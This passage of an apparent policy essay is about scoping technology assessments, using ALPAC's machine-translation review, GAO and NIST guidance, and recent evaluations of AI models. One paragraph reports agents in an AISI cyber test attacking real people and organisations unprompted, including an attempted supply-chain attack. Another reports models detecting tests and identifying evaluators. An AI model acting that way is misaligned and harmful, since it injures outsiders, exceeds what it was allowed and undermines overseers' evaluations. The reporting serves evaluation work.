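A model can also score highly and still be unreliable. Its best performance usually matters most for misuse, because an attacker can try again, but someone who relies on it for work needs to know how badly it can perform. If a model gets each step of a 20-step job right 97% of the time, and its errors are independent, it completes the job without a mistake only 54% of the time. Tests designed to reveal dangerous abilities are therefore a poor guide for a department choosing an office assistant. The US centre has also agreed to help evaluate models for federal procurement, which needs different tests.

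### What ministers and the public hear

CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 Pro lagged behind the best American models by about eight months, based on how many months earlier American models had reached a similar combined score. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, the model matched American ones that were only about two months old. AISI looked only at cyber security and found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 performed like leading closed models from four to seven months earlier.

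The centre's estimate deserves more trust than DeepSeek's, because the centre committed to its benchmarks beforehand and some of them were not public. The British figure is just as legitimate but measures something different, and an official worried about hacking should prefer it. The centre's report on GLM-5.2 likewise gives two estimates, matching its overall capabilities to a model from December 2025 and its cyber capabilities to one from February 2026.

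Officials often make broader claims than the evaluators. In September 2025 the centre found that DeepSeek's models trailed American ones in performance, cost, security and adoption. Lutnick then declared that "American AI dominates", a claim about two countries' industries based on a comparison with one company's models. The finding on cost was soon out of date, because by May 2026 the centre had found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks.

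British statements have also been broad. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* says that the institute had tested more than 30 models since 2023 and had mostly shared the results within government and with AI companies. The public report of December 2025 covered cyber security, biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and human influence. The UK government's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025) promised an authoritative picture of what the most advanced systems "can and cannot currently do". The evaluators had good evidence of what models could do in the fields covered, but much less of what models could not do, because the report left out many fields and a model may fail a test when evaluators have not drawn out its full ability.

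The assessment of Kimi K3 is a better example of such statements. Its title and main findings refer to cyber capabilities, and it makes no claim about the model's general quality. That restraint was justified, because a reader who took the cyber result as a verdict on the whole model would have misjudged its commercial prospects. According to Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026), developers in blind tests preferred Kimi K3 to every leading American model for building the visible parts of websites and apps.

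Even a carefully worded result may not hold outside the test. The February 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described an "evaluation gap", meaning that performance in pre-release tests does not reliably predict how useful or risky models will be in practice. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use. In April 2026, AISI reported that an agent in a closed test environment had worked out the institute's name and the identity of a staff member, despite precautions.

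Evaluators can also discover one danger while testing for another. During a routine AISI cyber evaluation in 2026, AI agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. One model, Mythos 5, attempted a supply-chain attack, tampering with software that other people depend on. The evaluation was meant to measure whether models could carry out attacks in a simulation, not whether they would attack outsiders on their own initiative. AISI already ran separate tests for misbehaviour, and it soon had one for this kind. In September it reported that GPT-6 Astra made unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

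## How to set the scope of an AI assessment

Most of the errors in these cases happened at an identifiable step of a review, so they suggest what reviewers could do differently there. But the cases are few, and several are famous because something went wrong, so they support rules for avoiding known mistakes better than they support a method for reaching correct verdicts.

Official guidance already contains some of these rules. GAO gives the fullest advice on assessing a technology as a whole. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises independent evaluators on testing AI models.

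| Rule | Case that suggests it | Existing advice |
|---|---|---|
| Say whether the review answers the purchasing question or the technology question | ALPAC's remit | The International Network recommends stating a purpose |
| Justify the test application and name the uses left out | Lighthill's categories | GAO and the International Network recommend this |
| Include people outside the sponsor's field | DECHEMA's study of biotechnology | GAO recommends this |
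| Measure the rate of improvement as well as the present level | ALPAC's reliance on current costs | GAO suggests extrapolating where possible |
| Estimate demand or misuse at a much lower cost | Darwin's estimate of one computer | Inferred from the case |
| Say what a negative result does not show | ALPAC's forecast, and today's capability evaluations | The International Network recommends limiting claims |
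| Fix in advance what would reopen the verdict | The long pause in funding after ALPAC | GAO recommends monitoring; the fixed trigger is inferred |

### Deciding what to ask, and whom

ALPAC's sponsors asked about a general field, and the committee answered mostly as a buyer would. A sentence in the terms of reference could have prevented confusion by stating, for example, that the review would decide only whether three named agencies should pay for machine translation in the next three years. A sponsor that also wants to know what the technology could become should ask for a separate verdict, because that question requires different evidence.

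The International Network tells evaluators to decide first why they are doing an evaluation, since the purpose affects every later choice. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft four-stage method for building an assessment around an organisation's own goals, which suits the purchasing question well. Readers who see only a quoted conclusion can easily lose sight of the assessment's purpose, so reviewers should repeat the purpose in the conclusion.

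GAO recognises that the scope is hard to set for a technology with broad applications. It suggests that teams list several possible scopes, explain the trade-offs of each and discuss them with the people concerned. This is better than only recording omissions at the end, because critics can object while the scope can still be changed. Sutherland and Michie could dispute Lighthill's categories only after he had built his survey around them.

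The International Network asks evaluators to define exactly what they are measuring, acknowledge what they exclude and explain why they chose their tasks. It also warns that automatic grading can lead evaluators to measure what a computer can score rather than what they wanted to know.

Reviewers can also list what the test application requires of the technology and name known uses with different requirements. If the 1940 gas turbine committee had compared ships and aircraft this way, its members might have looked more closely at the weight figure they had taken from ground-based machines.

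Someone with a different use in mind is more likely to notice such differences. GAO advises teams to seek out people who disagree, including people abroad and groups that the technology could affect in different ways. It also suggests asking experts to recommend others. DECHEMA's group would have benefited from a scientist doing basic biochemical research. Lighthill's case shows that being an outsider is not enough. The most useful outsiders would use the technology for another purpose or be harmed by it.

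### Improvement and lower prices

One measurement gives a technology's present level, but reviewers need at least two to estimate how fast it is improving. They should also measure the older method, because it may be improving too.

ALPAC's prices show how much this can matter. The Air Force's post-edited machine translation cost $36 per 1,000 Russian words, and the Joint Publications Research Service charged the equivalent of $21.60. If the machine's cost falls by a fraction *a* each year and the Service's by a fraction *b*, the two are equal after *t* years, where

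36(1 − *a*)ᵗ = 21.60(1 − *b*)ᵗ

Suppose the machine's cost falls by 10% a year and the Service's stays the same. The two costs will be equal in about five years. If the Service's cost also falls by 5% a year, it will take more than nine years. If the machine's cost falls by only 3% a year and the Service's does not change, it will take about 17 years. These rates are invented, but a committee that knew the real ones could have told its sponsors when to reassess the machine.

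For emerging technologies, GAO suggests using existing data, extrapolating where possible, and "roadmapping" (setting out the steps by which a technology might develop). Reviewers should treat any extrapolation with caution, especially over decades, but if they leave out the trend, they are assuming that nothing will change.

To estimate latent demand, reviewers could ask people what they would buy at half and at a tenth of the present price. People may overstate this, so a small trial with real charges would be better. ALPAC could have proposed charging some users of the free translation programme, since even a few months of paid orders would have been better evidence of demand than the long queue for free translations.

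When assessing misuse, evaluators should also ask who would attempt an attack that now takes an expert 20 hours if a beginner could start one for a few dollars. They will rarely be able to give a single figure for demand or misuse, but they could give high, middle and low estimates, as GAO recommends where the effects of a policy are uncertain.

### How the choice of measure changes the verdict

Reviewers who test the right use can still mislead readers if they measure it at the wrong point. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They compared developers who adopted AI tools with similarly active developers in the same calendar week one year earlier, which reduced the risk that the comparison group included people privately using the tools.

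The tools included autocomplete that suggests code as the developer types, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that carry out a task alone.

| Measure | Increase with autocomplete | Increase with all three kinds of tool |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | About 1,630% |
| Commits (sets of changes that a developer records together) | 36% | 180% |
| Releases (versions packaged for users) | 10% | 30% |

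A reviewer would report that AI had nearly tripled programmers' output if they counted commits, but had raised it by less than a third if they counted releases. Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces and found that new apps had become more common in three of them, but that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any.

Their explanation is that people still have to review changes and prepare releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that more code from AI is a poor replacement for the human work that follows. A simplified version of their model, with one stage and equal weights, is

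*y* = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Here *y* is finished output, *x* is the supply of code and *h* is the human work of reviewing and releasing it. All three equal 1 before AI. If AI doubles the supply of code and the human work stays the same, output rises by 21%. Even an unlimited supply would raise output by only 26%.

An employer that wants finished software should therefore give releases more weight than commits. But releases are a weaker guide to what AI could eventually do, because the gain in releases would grow if AI took over more of the reviewing. The increase in releases was three times as large with all the tools as with autocomplete alone.

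The study also omits software that companies write for their own use. The researchers could judge quality only indirectly, from ratings and downloads, and they cannot tell whether the new apps have few users because the apps are poor or because people have not found them yet. A reviewer who measured app use would reach the most sceptical conclusion, but might be measuring it too early.

### Reporting a failure and planning another look

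Readers can learn little from a negative result unless they know what the test could have detected. Ten failed attacks in a row, for example, are only weak evidence that a model's success rate is below 10%. If the attempts are independent, evaluators need 29 straight failures to rule out a rate of 10% or more with 95% confidence. Evaluators should report the smallest success rate their test could rule out, along with the date, the model version, and the tools and computing time they gave the model.

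The International Network's guidance covers part of this by advising evaluators on elicitation and on limiting their claims. But it excludes the interpretation of results, which is where a finding about one use can become a judgment of the whole technology.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces the US centre's draft, which has a section on analysing and reporting results. According to Executive Gov, the draft advises evaluators to qualify their claims and avoid overgeneralising.

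Reviewers should also decide beforehand what would make them reassess the technology. GAO tells teams to monitor the subject to keep their knowledge current. A specific trigger would make this monitoring harder to neglect. It needs a measurable threshold, a date for checking it and a named office responsible for the check. ALPAC did not say how large a need for machine translation would have changed its view, or who should watch for such a need.

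### ALPAC's terms of reference, rewritten

Under these rules, the three agencies might have given ALPAC the following instructions:

1. Decide whether the Department of Defense, the Central Intelligence Agency and the National Science Foundation should pay for machine translation of Russian documents in the next three years.
2. Give a separate opinion on what computer processing of language could become useful for in the next 20 years, and on the research needed to find out.
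3. For the second question, study at least one organisation that translates between several languages and one whose readers might accept rough text. List the other known uses of language processing that you did not study.
4. Include a member who manages translation outside the US government.
5. Run older and newer systems on the same ordinary text. Compare the results with finished human translation and with quick dictated translation.
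6. Estimate how much translation people would order at $20, $10, $5 and $2 per 1,000 words.
7. For every negative finding, name the systems, texts, readers and prices to which it applies.
8. Propose a level of quality or cost at which the National Science Foundation should reopen the question, and have it check every three years.

The committee could have followed these instructions without foreseeing the Internet or neural networks. It already knew about the multilingual Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg, the system at Ispra and the demand for free translations.

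| ALPAC's finding | Result under the new terms |
|---|---|
| Raw machine output was much worse than human translation | Stands, for the systems and texts in the tests |
| Post-editing saved no time on average | Stands, for output of that quality |
| Finished machine translation cost too much | Stands, with stronger support |
| The government should fund linguistics as a science | Stands |
| There was no shortage of translation | Becomes "no shortage at present prices" |
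| Raw output saved money only for documents with up to 17 readers | Becomes a range of 17 to 83, depending on reading speed |
| There was no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation | Splits into separate findings on finished and rough translation |

ALPAC printed a breakdown of the Air Force's expenses that supports the finding on cost, although it did not use the breakdown for that purpose. Post-editing accounted for 31% of the $36. If the machine's output had needed no editing, the finished translation would still have cost about $25, more than the $21.60 that the Joint Publications Research Service charged. The largest expense, at 40%, was recomposing the pages. Better translation software alone would not have made the Air Force's service competitive. Similarly, faster coding has increased commits much more than releases.

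Machine translation might also have compared poorly with dictation. In a 1963 experiment, interpreters dictated translations of United Nations minutes at 21 words a minute, while translators producing full translations worked at 5.4 words a minute, and their translations were scarcely better. ALPAC cautioned that scientific papers would be harder to dictate because of their charts and formulas. Even so, an agency that wanted cheap, rough text might have done better to buy dictating machines than machine translation.

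The new terms would therefore probably have led to the same advice on buying finished translations. The main difference is that the committee would have left a question about rough translations open and included a plan for answering it. It is much less clear that research budgets would have changed, because several projects had closed before the committee reported.

### Objections to a wider scope

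The new instructions would have taken longer to carry out and probably cost more than the $59,000 the sponsors provided. Slowness is a serious fault in a review and was one of the complaints against the Office of Technology Assessment. GAO suggests publishing findings as they become available, so that a sponsor can get the answer to its urgent question first. NIST says automated benchmarks cannot meet every evaluation objective but may be particularly useful when time, expertise or money is short.

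The rules also differ greatly in how long they take to follow. Reviewers can take an afternoon to state the question, name the omitted uses and explain what a negative result does not show. A second test application or a trial of several prices may take months. An office with two weeks to answer a member of Congress can follow the quicker rules and say that it has not attempted the others.

A more troubling objection is that supporters of a failing technology can use a broad remit to excuse any amount of optimism. They can always say that reviewers tested the wrong use, or that demand will appear when the price falls. The Japanese planners of the Fifth Generation project had a broad view of what computers might do and still made an expensive mistake.

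Fixed thresholds are a partial solution because they can apply to favourable verdicts as well as unfavourable ones. A funder that approves research because of latent demand should state what price or quality the researchers must reach, and by when, for funding to continue. Meeting a target does not guarantee further funding, however. The American speech programme of the 1970s met its target and still received no follow-on funding.

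Agencies also have to answer their own questions. The Department of Defense had no duty to work out what machine translation might be worth to a Japanese manufacturer, and would have deserved criticism for spending its budget on this. The National Science Foundation, which had a wider interest in research, was better placed to pay for the second half of the rewritten remit. A narrow review causes trouble mainly when it is the only one, so a security agency can reasonably test AI models only for their use in cyberattacks, as long as it says so and another body examines the other uses.

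### The Collingridge dilemma

Even a well-designed review may come at the wrong time. In 1980 the British scholar David Collingridge argued that a technology is easiest to steer when people know least about its harmful effects. He wrote that "by the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). For example, governments began to clean up car exhaust only after millions of cars were on the road, when manufacturers and drivers had a great deal to lose from new rules.

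*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, compares this dilemma with 40 years of experience and finds it real but not absolute. New technologies often do harm in familiar ways. A new kind of factory may release a pollutant that chemists already understand, so regulators do not have to wait for injuries before acting. Nuclear power was harder to analyse, but it had relatively few sites and technically competent operators, which made precautions easier to enforce.

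The article finds risks harder to manage when they depend on how people respond to a technology, or when the technology's capabilities are diffuse, expansive and weakly defined. Many general-purpose technologies fit that description. It also observes that formal technology assessments have rarely guided collective decisions about risks in advance. Better rules on scope would not by themselves change this, because a sponsor can ignore even a good review.

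According to Genus and Stirling, people who cite Collingridge's dilemma often neglect his remedies. He wanted decisions that people could correct later, and technologies that would still work tolerably if the planners were wrong. He also favoured keeping several technical options available and building systems from many small units rather than a few very large ones.

For an early review, this means considering many uses but recommending steps that are easy to reverse. A later review can concentrate on the uses that have turned out to matter. Collingridge worried mainly about technologies that become hard to control after people adopt them, but rejecting a technology can also be hard to reverse, because researchers find other work and students choose other subjects. Keeping an option open also costs money. One centre of the size Pierce proposed for linguistics would have cost $600,000 to $700,000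 a year, or about 5% of what the government was spending on translation. The sponsors could reasonably have paid that to keep one group working on practical translation, or decided that they had better uses for the money.
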